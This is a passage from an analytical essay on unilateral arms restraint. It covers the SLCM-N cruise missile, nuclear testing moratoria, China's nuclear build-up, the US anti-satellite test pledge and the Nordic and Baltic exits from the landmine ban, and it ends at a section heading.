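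Five years later the first Trump administration proposed a new one, known as SLCM-N (sea-launched cruise missile, nuclear). It wanted to reassure allies and to answer Russia's violation of a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2022) records that the administration also wanted to give Russia an incentive to negotiate cuts in its tactical weapons. One-sided restraint had not produced those cuts, so the administration hoped to get them by threatening to end that restraint. No agreement on such cuts has followed.

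The Biden administration tried to cancel the nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile in 2022. The Navy called it "cost prohibitive", said it would arrive too late to meet the need, and expected cancellation to save $2.1 billion over five years. Congress kept funding it, and a defence law for fiscal 2024 required the government to put it into service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025).

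Supporters and critics of the new missile disagree about how the United States can already respond to a limited Russian nuclear strike. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who ran the Navy's nuclear weapons programmes, told Congress that American options were limited. Wolfe (2026), in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, argues that submarines could keep the missile near a conflict without an ally's permission to base it there. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which opposes the missile as "a costly hedge built on an existing hedge," answers that the United States already has low-yield bombs, air-launched cruise missiles and a low-yield warhead for its submarine-launched ballistic missiles.

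The critics are right that a president already has ways to reply with a small nuclear weapon. Wolfe is more persuasive about where the weapons are and who has to agree to their presence. Both sides are guessing about whether that would change a Russian leader's mind.

The Navy will not have the missile at sea for years. The programme passed its first formal acquisition milestone in December 2025. Salem (2026), in *Williams*, reported in April that the White House had left the missile out of its fiscal 2027 budget request, though the head of the nuclear weapons agency said the administration still supported it and would include it the following year. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation process* (2026), Senator Deb Fischer warned that the gap could make the Navy miss its deadline.

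Work has continued anyway, helped by $2 billion that Congress set aside for the missile in a 2025 budget law. On 23 September 2026 the Navy signed five prototype agreements for the missile and its launch canisters. They run until the end of 2027 and are worth $743.6 million in total, according to The Vanguard USA's *SLCM-N nuclear cruise missile gets $743.6M for prototypes*. Raytheon won one of the missile agreements. In late November, Naval News' *U.S. Navy Taps Raytheon to Advance SLCM-N Nuclear Cruise Missile* (2026) reported that Raytheon was working on its design with Anduril, a newer weapons company, and two other firms.

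Congress wants a small number of missiles ready by September 2032 and the first full capability two years later. If the Navy meets the earlier date, Bush's withdrawal will have kept such missiles off American submarines for about forty years. The Navy has also said it wants the missile on a planned class of battleships, which would put nuclear weapons back on surface ships.

There has been no comparable campaign to bring back nuclear artillery. Conventional weapons took over its whole job, but they could not fully replace the cruise missile, which also had a political use as a limited nuclear threat close to a rival.

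### Moscow stops testing first

Gorbachev's speech of 5 October 1991 also announced a one-year halt in nuclear tests. The last Soviet test had taken place a year earlier, in October 1990, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. The Soviet Union had carried out 468 of its 715 tests in Kazakhstan, but Gorbachev had little choice about the main test site there, Semipalatinsk, because a popular protest movement had forced it to close. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* treats those protests as an important catalyst for what followed.

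American campaigners used the Soviet halt to press Congress for a matching halt. The United States kept testing while Congress debated, and carried out its last nuclear test, Divider, in Nevada on 23 September 1992. Congress approved the halt that month as part of a larger spending bill. Bush objected strongly but signed the bill in early October. He promised to undo the halt the next year, but lost the election a month later. Engineers in Nevada had almost finished preparing the next test, a joint one with Britain named Icecap, but it never took place.

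The law stopped testing for nine months, then allowed up to 15 more tests before a permanent ban began in October 1996. The ban would lapse if another country tested after it began. President Clinton extended the halt in July 1993 and never conducted any of the 15 tests.

Not all other countries stopped testing. China tested in October 1993 and continued until July 1996, and France carried out a last series in 1995 and 1996. The United States could have cited these tests as a reason to resume its own, but it did not. By the Arms Control Association's count, it had carried out 1,030 tests to China's total of 45. Each Chinese test narrowed this very large gap in experience but did not make American warheads less reliable, so testing in reply would have brought little benefit.

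In 1996 governments agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. It has 187 signatories, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, by 51 to 48. China has signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States. As signatories, all three have accepted a general legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Beyond that duty, their restraint still depends on the testing halt each declared for itself.

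Two earlier halts to nuclear testing had failed. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain all stopped testing in 1958, but at the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, promising only to give notice first. The Soviet Union prepared in secret and resumed on 1 September 1961 with more than fifty explosions in about two months, including the largest in history. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but was not ready to begin atmospheric tests until the following April. In August 1985 Gorbachev halted Soviet tests unilaterally. He extended the halt several times while the Reagan administration, which said it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, carried out more than twenty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

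In both periods at least one side still wanted new warhead designs and needed nuclear tests to prove that they worked. By 1992 the Cold War was over and the United States had little demand for new warheads, though it still had to be sure that its old ones would work.

### Research in place of explosions

The Clinton administration and Congress set up the stockpile stewardship programme to look after the warheads without exploding any. Technicians take some apart each year to check for ageing and replace parts that have deteriorated. Scientists X-ray mock warheads as they implode, and use lasers to create, on a tiny scale, some of the conditions inside a nuclear explosion. They then use supercomputers to combine the results with data from the old tests and predict how an ageing warhead would behave. The programme costs about $25 billion a year.

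The programme also includes subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress real plutonium. There is too little plutonium, or it is arranged in the wrong way, to sustain a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release particles called neutrons that split more atoms. In a nuclear explosion the chain reaction sustains itself and grows, and the material is called supercritical. The American halt allows subcritical experiments but forbids any supercritical test, however small.

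In 1999 many senators doubted that the programme would work, but there has since been good evidence that it does. Rusten (2026) reports in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* that the energy and defence secretaries have certified every year since 1996 that the United States has no technical or military need to resume explosive tests. Officials from both parties have signed these certifications, which makes them more persuasive than the arguments of groups that campaign for a test ban.

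The research can show that an existing design still works, but it does not replace everything that tests did. A 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that even experienced nuclear states could probably not deploy new types of strategic weapon outside their range of test experience without several large test explosions. A mutual halt therefore helps the country with the most test data keep its advantage. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists agree other countries would follow if the United States resumed full tests, and would use the chance to catch up. Rusten thinks China would gain most from a general return to testing but is very unlikely to go first while the United States and Russia hold back.

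### Burevestnik, Poseidon and Trump's order

In late October 2025 President Putin announced successful tests of two new weapons. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with, in principle, unlimited range. Poseidon is a large nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean. Putin had presented both in 2018 as ways to get past American missile defences, which no treaty had limited since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Russia was keeping its nuclear threat credible with new delivery systems, which the halt to nuclear test explosions did not restrict.

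A delivery test checks whether a weapon can reach its target. Engineers test the engine, guidance and range without setting off a nuclear warhead. The test ban treaty covers only explosions, so it does not ban running the reactors that Burevestnik and Poseidon carry, which control their chain reactions to produce steady power. The United States tests delivery systems too. Wolfe counts 197 successful flight tests of its Trident II submarine missile, many of them since 1992.

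Within days of the Russian announcements, and just before meeting China's president Xi Jinping, Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", effective immediately. He gave other countries' testing programmes as the reason. He also wrote about the size of Russia's arsenal and predicted that China's would catch up within five years. In a television interview broadcast that weekend, he said that Russia and China were already testing secretly.

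An explosive American test would not address most of these complaints. It would not shoot down a Burevestnik or slow China's production of warheads. Russia could have built both delivery systems just as easily if the United States had kept testing, so the harm they do does not count towards L in the earlier criterion. Secret explosive tests would count, because a country that stopped testing could fall behind one that kept testing in secret.

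American officials had been making that accusation since 2019. They said Russia had not kept to the American "zero-yield" rule against supercritical tests, and they raised concerns about China. The suspected tests probably released very little energy. The declared halts contain no agreed definition of a test, so Russia or China may have promised less than the United States did. A halt has some of the weakness that Schelling saw in partial halts when governments dispute how small an explosion counts as a test, even if they all say they have stopped testing.

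Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon said that Trump's order meant system tests and "non-critical" tests, not nuclear explosions. The White House did not confirm this. Putin told his officials to submit proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests, but his spokesman said this was not an order to begin preparing. The spokesman said Russia would keep to its halt on testing but would test if the United States did. China called on the United States to keep to its halt and denied testing in secret.

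### The accusation against China, and the position in late 2026

On 6 February 2026, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted explosive nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden its activity by decoupling. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, explains that in an ordinary underground test the device sits close against the rock, which carries much of the shock to distant sensors (NNSA, 2026). In a decoupled test, the device explodes inside a large chamber, and the sensors pick up a much weaker signal.

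China called the allegation an outright lie and accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. The organization that monitors the test ban treaty said its network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test at the time. On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, added that one of the network's stations in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 on the day of the alleged test. The organization replied that it had found two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the level the network can identify as explosions, which is equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT. The organization could not say what had caused them.

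The seismic record therefore neither proves nor disproves the American charge against China. The United States may have other intelligence, but it has not published enough for outsiders to judge. Inspectors could visit the site only if the treaty were in force, which cannot happen until the United States, China and several other countries ratify it. As a smaller step in the meantime, Rusten suggests that the nuclear powers place neutron detectors at one another's test sites to show whether an experiment had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction.

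On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a large non-nuclear explosion underground in Nevada. It used chemical explosives in a cavity about 300 metres down to imitate a decoupled nuclear test, and the government said the data would help it detect real ones. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the accusation against China. Russia had questioned similar American experiments in 2023 and 2024.

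There is no public evidence that the United States or Russia has carried out an explosive nuclear test since Trump's order, but the latest reports on this are from October 2026. One of them, Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, says Washington had still not made clear whether it would resume explosive tests.

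## China's small nuclear arsenal

When China stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996, it had far fewer of them than the United States or Russia, and it kept its arsenal small for more than twenty years. It developed cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and conventional missiles to pressure the United States without threatening to start a nuclear war. But since about 2020 it has expanded its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country, though it still promises not to use nuclear weapons first.

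### A small force for retaliation

When China carried out its first nuclear test, in October 1964, it promised to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. India is the only other country with such a policy, and it attaches conditions, according to CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the podcast ChinaTalk that geography helps explain China's promise, because an invading army would exhaust itself in so large a country and China therefore did not need nuclear weapons to stop one.

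A nuclear force meant only for retaliation can be small if some of it survives the first strike. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Mao Zedong telling the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. In the mid-1980s the United States had more than 20,000 warheads and the Soviet Union nearly 40,000. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 1984 American military intelligence estimated that China had between 150 and 360 warheads and could have more than 800 by 1994. That growth had still not happened by 2020, when the Pentagon put the total in the low 200s.

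China's poverty explains some of this restraint. In *The Bomb is Back*, Zhao (2026) rejects the popular idea that Chinese leaders had special insight into how few nuclear weapons a country needs. Mao compared racing the superpowers to a beggar competing with a king over treasures. In 1969, he had the army prepare for nuclear war.

China's restraint looks more deliberate under Deng Xiaoping. China developed a neutron bomb in 1988 but, like Carter a decade earlier, decided not to deploy it. It also ended work on two types of tactical warhead. Zhang adds that in the 1980s, once China's force could strike back at Soviet cities, China stopped expanding it and stopped making nuclear material for warheads. By 2010 China had the world's second-largest economy and could have paid for a much bigger arsenal, so poverty no longer explains its restraint.

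### How China found a substitute for nuclear threats

In *Strategic Substitution*, Cunningham (2022) set out a theory of how China managed without nuclear threats, and she expanded it in her 2025 book *Under the Nuclear Shadow*. She starts from what she calls the limited war dilemma, in which a government wants to use its armed forces to coerce a nuclear-armed rival without setting off a nuclear war. Pakistan and Russia have dealt with this by threatening to use nuclear weapons first, while the United States since the Cold War has relied on conventional forces strong enough to win outright.

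China faced the dilemma over Taiwan, which it claims and the United States might defend. In 1995 and 1996, China fired missiles into the waters around the island, and the United States sent aircraft carriers in response. Chinese leaders concluded that a war over Taiwan would probably mean fighting the United States, whose conventional forces they could not match. Cunningham calls this a leverage deficit. A government with such a deficit can expect either to back down humiliatingly in the next crisis or to fight a war it will probably lose.

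In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but China's leaders did not believe it. President Jiang Zemin told the armed forces to urgently find new means of pressure. According to *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, the chief of the general staff then warned that the armed forces had to work out how to win from a position of inferiority, and small groups of officers studied the Kosovo war and developed recommendations that eventually reached Jiang.

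The officers wanted weapons they could develop quickly and credibly threaten to use. Conventional forces able to defeat the United States would take decades to build. China already had nuclear weapons, but Zhu Guangya, a scientist who oversaw Chinese warhead design, doubted that threatening to use them first would work against an opponent who could retaliate with its own. Cyberweapons, anti-satellite weapons and precision conventional missiles were faster to develop than a superior army, and threats to use them were more believable than nuclear threats because these weapons would do far less damage.

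Cunningham argues that these weapons put pressure on an opponent by making a small war more likely to grow. They can do widespread damage that the other side cannot easily prevent, and using them breaks a limit that both sides might otherwise observe. They also raise the risk of nuclear war, because China can put nuclear warheads on some of the same missiles, and a strike on satellites or computer networks could disable systems that American nuclear forces depend on. China would in effect be challenging the United States to be the first to use a nuclear weapon.

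China decided on conventional missiles in December 1995, on cyberattacks after the embassy bombing, and on anti-satellite weapons a few years later. Chance played a part in the missile decision. Chinese companies had developed short-range conventional missiles to sell in the Middle East, but American pressure blocked the exports. The military branch that operated China's nuclear missiles was looking for a role in smaller wars, and it took over the conventional missiles.

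The new weapons raised s, the offset in the earlier test, because China could use them to counter part of the American conventional advantage without dropping its no-first-use promise.

### How well the theory holds up

In a talk at UCLA, Cunningham said she tested the theory by tracing the decision behind each weapon through hundreds of Chinese-language sources, such as chronologies of military leaders' lives and army research publications, and by interviewing more than 50 Chinese experts. She began each history well before the crisis that preceded the decision, and found that China had the technical basis to pursue the weapon earlier. She also compared each weapon with a similar one that China wanted mainly for fighting. This is good evidence that the crises, not just new technology, prompted the decisions.

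Zhao accepts that the Taiwan crisis exposed a military weakness, but he sees the embassy bombing as a political humiliation that did not stem from the lack of any particular weapon. China's leaders drew the broader conclusion that the United States was pushing them around because they looked weak. Kania (2025), in *The Logic of Strategic Substitution*, thinks the military and political motives were closely entwined, since each crisis also displayed American military power. The disagreement matters for what came later because a government can stop once it has filled a specific gap, but may go on to build nuclear weapons too if its aim is to look stronger.

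Kania also doubts that China can make its threats clear. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Western governments link to China, placed malicious software in American infrastructure. Chinese officials reportedly surprised their American counterparts by saying this was a response to US support for Taiwan, but it is unclear from public reports whether China meant to punish, coerce or deter. Cunningham acknowledges that no serious crisis has tested strategic substitution. The United States is also making its satellite networks harder to disable, and China has become more wary of cyber retaliation because it increasingly depends on computers.

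Substitution cannot explain the first thirty years of China's small nuclear arsenal, because China did not decide to build the substitute weapons for coercion until 1995. It does help to explain why China did not turn to nuclear threats after that, as it prepared for a possible war with the United States. The substitutes could not fully replace nuclear weapons. The threat of a cyberattack might keep Washington out of a war over Taiwan, but China still needed nuclear missiles that could survive an attack in order to promise nuclear retaliation.

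### The build-up of the 2020s

In March 2020 China began building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, with 320 silos in total. The Pentagon estimates that China's nuclear stockpile roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024.

| Year | Chinese warheads | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 290 | Zhang |
| 2020 | Low 200s | Pentagon |
| 2022 | More than 400 | Pentagon |
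| 2023 | More than 500 | Pentagon |
| 2024 | Low 600s | Pentagon |
| 2026 | About 620 | Kristensen and colleagues |
| 2030 | More than 1,000 (projection) | Pentagon |

The Pentagon's latest report, from December 2025, says warhead production slowed in 2024 but keeps the projection for 2030. Korda (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon has not repeated its 2022 forecast of about 1,500 warheads by 2035.

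The estimate of 620 warheads comes from Kristensen and colleagues, who work outside government, but it is not fully independent of the Pentagon's. They can match the official total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles, but the researchers have not confirmed this from commercial satellite images.

El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025. It would need to add about 76 a year to get from 620 to 1,000 by the end of 2030. The forecast could still prove right, since American predictions have been wrong in both directions. They were far too high in the 1980s, but in 2025 the general in charge of American nuclear forces said China had "outpaced every previous estimate"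 (Schneider 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*). Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have far fewer than the United States, with about 3,700, or Russia, with about 4,400.

The build-up also puts some strain on the no-first-use promise. According to the Pentagon, China is preparing to launch its missiles on warning, meaning after it detects an attack but before the incoming warheads explode. China can argue that this is still retaliation, but in 2019 the head of arms control at its foreign ministry said publicly that launching on warning would be incompatible with the promise. A false alarm could also lead China to strike first by mistake.

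### Why China expanded its arsenal

American missile defence and conventional precision weapons could threaten a small nuclear force even if the United States built no more nuclear warheads. Suppose China has 20 missiles that can reach the United States, an American attack would destroy 80% of them, and American interceptors can stop ten. Four missiles survive the attack, and the interceptors stop them all. If China has 200 missiles, 40 survive and 30 get through. A larger arsenal would restore China's ability to retaliate, so the harm from American defences counts towards L in the earlier test. Cyberattacks and conventional missiles could offset little of that harm.

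If American technology had been enough to end China's restraint, the build-up should have come sooner. The United States installed its first missile interceptors in Alaska in 2004. Chinese experts had worried about missile defence and precision weapons for decades, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), China's leaders appeared to think that other things mattered more.

Zhang argues that China expanded its arsenal because its view of its main enemy changed. In the 1980s the United States was almost an ally, and China had hardly any ability to strike back at it. After 2011 Beijing came to regard the United States as its main adversary, and Chinese leaders settled the size of the new force during the military reforms of 2015–16. Silo construction in 2020 fits that schedule if planning took a few years. China could also expand without new nuclear tests because it had finished the warhead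 designs before it stopped testing.

Chinese experts told Cunningham that the United States had also become better at detecting the truck-mounted missiles that China had counted on hiding. China built its new silos beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, which is further evidence that it worried about conventional attack. But silos are easy to find, so they protect China's ability to retaliate only if there are too many to destroy or if China launches the missiles before the silos are hit.

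China has a newer worry that artificial intelligence will help the United States find its missiles. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation based on more than 100 recent Chinese studies. The studies are evidence of this fear, but they do not prove that the United States has the ability. They are too recent to explain why China's build-up began, but the fear may make China less willing to limit it.

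Another explanation is that President Xi Jinping wanted political leverage. He took power in 2012, so this fits the dates about as well as Zhang's account. Zhao argues that Xi believes a stronger arsenal will make the United States treat China more carefully, and that few people in his system can question this. Cunningham's interviewees mentioned both political leverage and a more secure ability to retaliate, but she now gives most weight to a change in who influences nuclear strategy inside China.

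Hindustan Times' *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up* goes further and argues that China wants parity with the United States and Russia. It cites a meeting of the three presidents in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, where Trump's push for nuclear negotiations produced only a vague promise of dialogue. But a country worried that its smaller force might not survive an attack would also refuse limits, so the refusal does not show that China wants parity. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the current expansion will produce parity. China has also barely acknowledged the silo fields, which is odd if it built them for prestige, although it did parade new nuclear missiles in Beijing in September 2025.

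Growing wealth explains why China could expand its nuclear arsenal, but not why it waited until about 2020. Its economy had been growing quickly for decades, and it already had enough nuclear material to double the arsenal. In the 1990s it had to choose between conventional missiles, warships and nuclear warheads, but by the 2010s it no longer did.

China's refusal to rely on nuclear threats lasted while it had other ways to put pressure on the United States, and Cunningham's evidence for a link between the two is convincing. It is less certain that American advances in missile defence and conventional weapons ended the small arsenal. China faced American interceptors for more than fifteen years before it started building the silo fields, so the interceptors were not enough by themselves to end it. They probably contributed once Beijing saw the United States as its main adversary, but nobody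 can say whether Xi would have kept a small force without them. Zhang expects the size of the build-up to depend heavily on which defences and strike weapons Washington builds. If he is right, American limits on missile defence should slow the build-up, but the United States is planning a larger shield, Golden Dome.

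## Two recent pledges tested by Russia: anti-satellite missiles and landmines

In November 2021, Russia used an anti-satellite weapon to destroy one of its own old satellites. Five months later, the United States pledged not to carry out such tests. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had already given up anti-personnel landmines under a treaty that Russia never joined. There is no public sign that the United States has withdrawn its pledge, but all five countries left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

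### The Russian test and the American pledge

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile launches from the ground, a ship or an aircraft and hits a satellite without entering orbit. Russia had fired its version, Nudol, at empty points in space several times before 2021, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. Its November 2021 test created about 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, took shelter in their capsules.

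Vice President Kamala Harris pledged on 18 April 2022 that the United States would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing" (White House, *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space*, 2022). The United States asked other countries to make the same pledge, but did not make its own conditional on theirs.

The pledge was narrow, because the United States could still develop such missiles, fire them at empty points in space and use them in a war. It was also giving up something it rarely did. Madhani (2022), in *White House commits to barring anti-satellite missile tests*, notes that the United States had destroyed a satellite fourteen years earlier, with an interceptor fired from a Navy warship.

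By December 2022 nine countries had followed, including Canada, Japan, Britain and France, according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022). That month the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to adopt *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), a resolution asking all states to make the pledge. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained. By October 2023, 37 countries had made the pledge, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Antisatellite Missile Tests*.

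Only four countries have destroyed a satellite with such a missile, and of those only the United States has joined the pledge. Most of the other members had never built one. Lithuania, for example, had no such missile to test, though its Foreign Ministry's *Lithuania commits not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests* calls the tests "destabilizing and irresponsible".

In Schelling's terms, the pledge was an invitation, and the two most important rivals declined it. There have still been no public reports of either one destroying another satellite with a missile since then.

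### Why the pledge cost little

When a government destroys a satellite, the fragments can hit any country's satellites. They circle the Earth at several kilometres a second, and at higher altitudes they stay in orbit for decades or longer. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, about 40% of which are still in orbit. The United States had more satellites than any other country in 2022, so it had the most to lose from further tests, including its own.

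The United States also kept other ways to attack a satellite. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that missile-defence interceptors and anti-satellite missiles need the same rocket motors, guidance and control systems. A missile can usually lift its payload about half as high as its maximum range, so an interceptor with a range of 2,000 kilometres could reach satellites about 1,000 kilometres up. A satellite can be an easier target than a missile because it follows a predictable path and does not release decoys. The United States can keep testing its interceptors against missiles without breaking the pledge. Secure World Foundation (2025) adds that the country could quickly develop weapons that attack from orbit.

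The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, an October 2026 article on rules for space, considers two objections a Pentagon planner might raise to the pledge. Commanders may not trust a weapon that nobody can test destructively, and a surprise from Russia or China might make a future president want the option back. The first objection has some merit for higher orbits. The satellite the Navy hit in 2008 was only about 250 kilometres up, and an interceptor's record against missiles is weaker evidence of what it could do much farther out. But the pledge still allows a test in which the interceptor flies close to a target and deliberately misses, which would resolve many of the same engineering questions.

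Critics at the United Nations complained that the pledge did not cover the development, deployment or use of anti-satellite weapons, or weapons based in space. Russia and China want a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, which would block American plans for interceptors there. The United States prefers rules about behaviour, such as the test pledge, which restrict the kind of missile tests that Russia and China have carried out. The Lowy Institute concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little of value. That is a fair criticism of the pledge as arms control, but giving up so little also helps to explain why a president has had little reason to drop it.

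### Russia's other ways to attack satellites

Shooting down satellites one at a time is a poor way to deny an enemy the use of a large network. SpaceX's Starlink, which Ukrainian forces depend on, has thousands of satellites and would work almost as well after losing a few. To stop Ukraine from using it, Russia needs a weapon that can disable many satellites at once.

In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use in space. WYSO's *U.S. acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026) describes a device that could wait in orbit for a long time before releasing a burst that would disable nearby satellites. Radiation from the explosion would disable some satellites at once. The Earth's magnetic field would trap charged particles, which would gradually damage the electronics of other satellites passing through them. Interfax-Ukraine's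 *NATO intelligence warns Russia may launch nuclear-armed Sputnik-S satellite in December* quotes General Stephen Whiting, head of US Space Command, who expects about a third of the satellites in low orbit to fail within hours or days and the rest over the following months. Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test conducted about 400 kilometres up in 1962, damaged several of the few satellites then in orbit.

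Russia would lose satellites too, but Western armed forces depend on them more. Security officials told German reporters that Russia might therefore gain a temporary military advantage. The indiscriminate harm that makes missile tests unattractive may thus do less to deter a government that is losing a war.

Placing a nuclear weapon in orbit would break the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, to which Russia belongs. Russia denies that it is developing such a weapon. In April 2024 it vetoed a Security Council resolution, proposed by the United States and Japan, that reaffirmed the treaty. China abstained, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). Russia called the resolution hypocritical and proposed a ban on all weapons in space, which also failed.

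The public evidence for the Russian device still consists mostly of official statements and leaks. In October 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that Russia "is developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon". On 23 November German media reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, before the end of the year, and that it had stood fully built near Moscow for several years. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, warns that these reports do not preserve the wording of the original intelligence. They variously say that Russia could launch the satellite, intends to or apparently plans to, and they leave out how confident the analysts were. The Russian embassy in Berlin called the story "unfounded", and German officials would not confirm it, according to Cook (2026), in *Is Russia about to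 launch a nuclear armed satellite?*

The American pledge did not cause this programme, because Russia was already preparing a substitute when the United States gave up destructive missile tests. In February 2022, two months before Harris's announcement, Russia launched Cosmos 2553, a satellite it may have used for early experiments on the effects of radiation. American officials also say that the work has gone on for years.

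Russia also has satellites that can change orbit and approach others. Common Dreams' *Accusing China of Weapon Test* mentions Russian "inspector" spacecraft that have followed American spy satellites. Such a craft could photograph its target, jam its signals or ram it. Since a satellite that can repair another can also disable it, its owner can claim a peaceful purpose until it attacks. The Insider's *Мы тоже испытываем оружие в космосе* refers to reports of another Russian weapon, which would spread clouds of metal pellets in orbit to disable satellites such as Starlink's. Testing it could create as much debris as a missile test, but the American pledge would not cover such a test.

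In wars, countries have so far attacked satellite services without destroying satellites. About an hour before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat network, which the Ukrainian armed forces used. The Secure World Foundation's 2026 report finds that current conflicts involve only non-destructive methods, including jamming and cyberattacks.

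The other two powers have also put weapons in orbit. On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, said that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons", the first time it had admitted to having any. He did not say what they were or how they worked. In late October China tested a weapon in low orbit that can hit a satellite with a projectile, according to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*. Two people who knew about the test said it left no dangerous debris. If they are right, countries can now develop weapons that strike satellites without creating the debris that the pledge was meant to prevent.

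### The pledge in late 2026

The pledge appears to be still in force, though the Trump administration says little about it. In a statement to the UN's disarmament committee, the United States (2025) called for non-binding measures in space but did not mention its own pledge, which is one. In July 2026 its delegate to a UN working group listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour and again left the pledge out. The Lowy Institute treated the pledge as current that October, and there is no public record that the administration has revoked or reaffirmed it. Trump said in early December that "we test weapons in space", but did not say what kind.

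Congress banned anti-satellite tests by law in the 1980s, but it has not written this pledge into law. Two resolutions backing the UN vote lapsed at the end of 2022. A president could drop the pledge in a speech, but may not need to drop it to test a new weapon. Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, would include interceptors based in orbit, which could also attack satellites. A missile fired from orbit is not a direct-ascent weapon, so even a destructive test of one would not technically break the pledge.

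### Joining the mine ban without Russia

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, comes close or touches a tripwire. The Ottawa Convention, which 122 countries signed in December 1997, bans members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring these mines and requires them to destroy the ones they have. It does not ban anti-vehicle mines or charges that a soldier sets off by command. Russia, China and the United States never joined.

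The landmine convention is a binding treaty among its members, but Russia is not one of them. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states border Russia and had no other likely enemy, so their restraint was one-sided with respect to the country they might have to fight.

The three Baltic states joined the landmine ban between 2003 and 2005, around the time they entered NATO and the European Union. Most European governments then thought a war with Russia was unlikely. Poland signed in 1997 but did not ratify until 2012. Finland also held out until 2012, because it was outside NATO and had a land border with Russia of about 1,340 kilometres, and its army regarded mines as a cheap way to slow an attacker on forest roads and tracks. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015.

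Finland's government set aside about €200 million in extra money to replace the mines. No single replacement could do everything a mine does, so the armed forces bought or planned several. Directional charges, which throw steel fragments in a fan shape when a soldier fires them, could cover a path or a clearing. Small drones could find enemy troops for artillery and rockets to hit from farther away.

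The convention allows these replacements because a soldier decides whom to attack with them, so they also depend on having a soldier there. A mine stays in place for months, in any weather and without a radio link, while a directional charge is useless if its operator has died or retreated. The replacements therefore compensated most for Finland's loss of mines where it had plenty of troops and working communications, and least along remote stretches of the border where it had neither.

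### Why the five countries left

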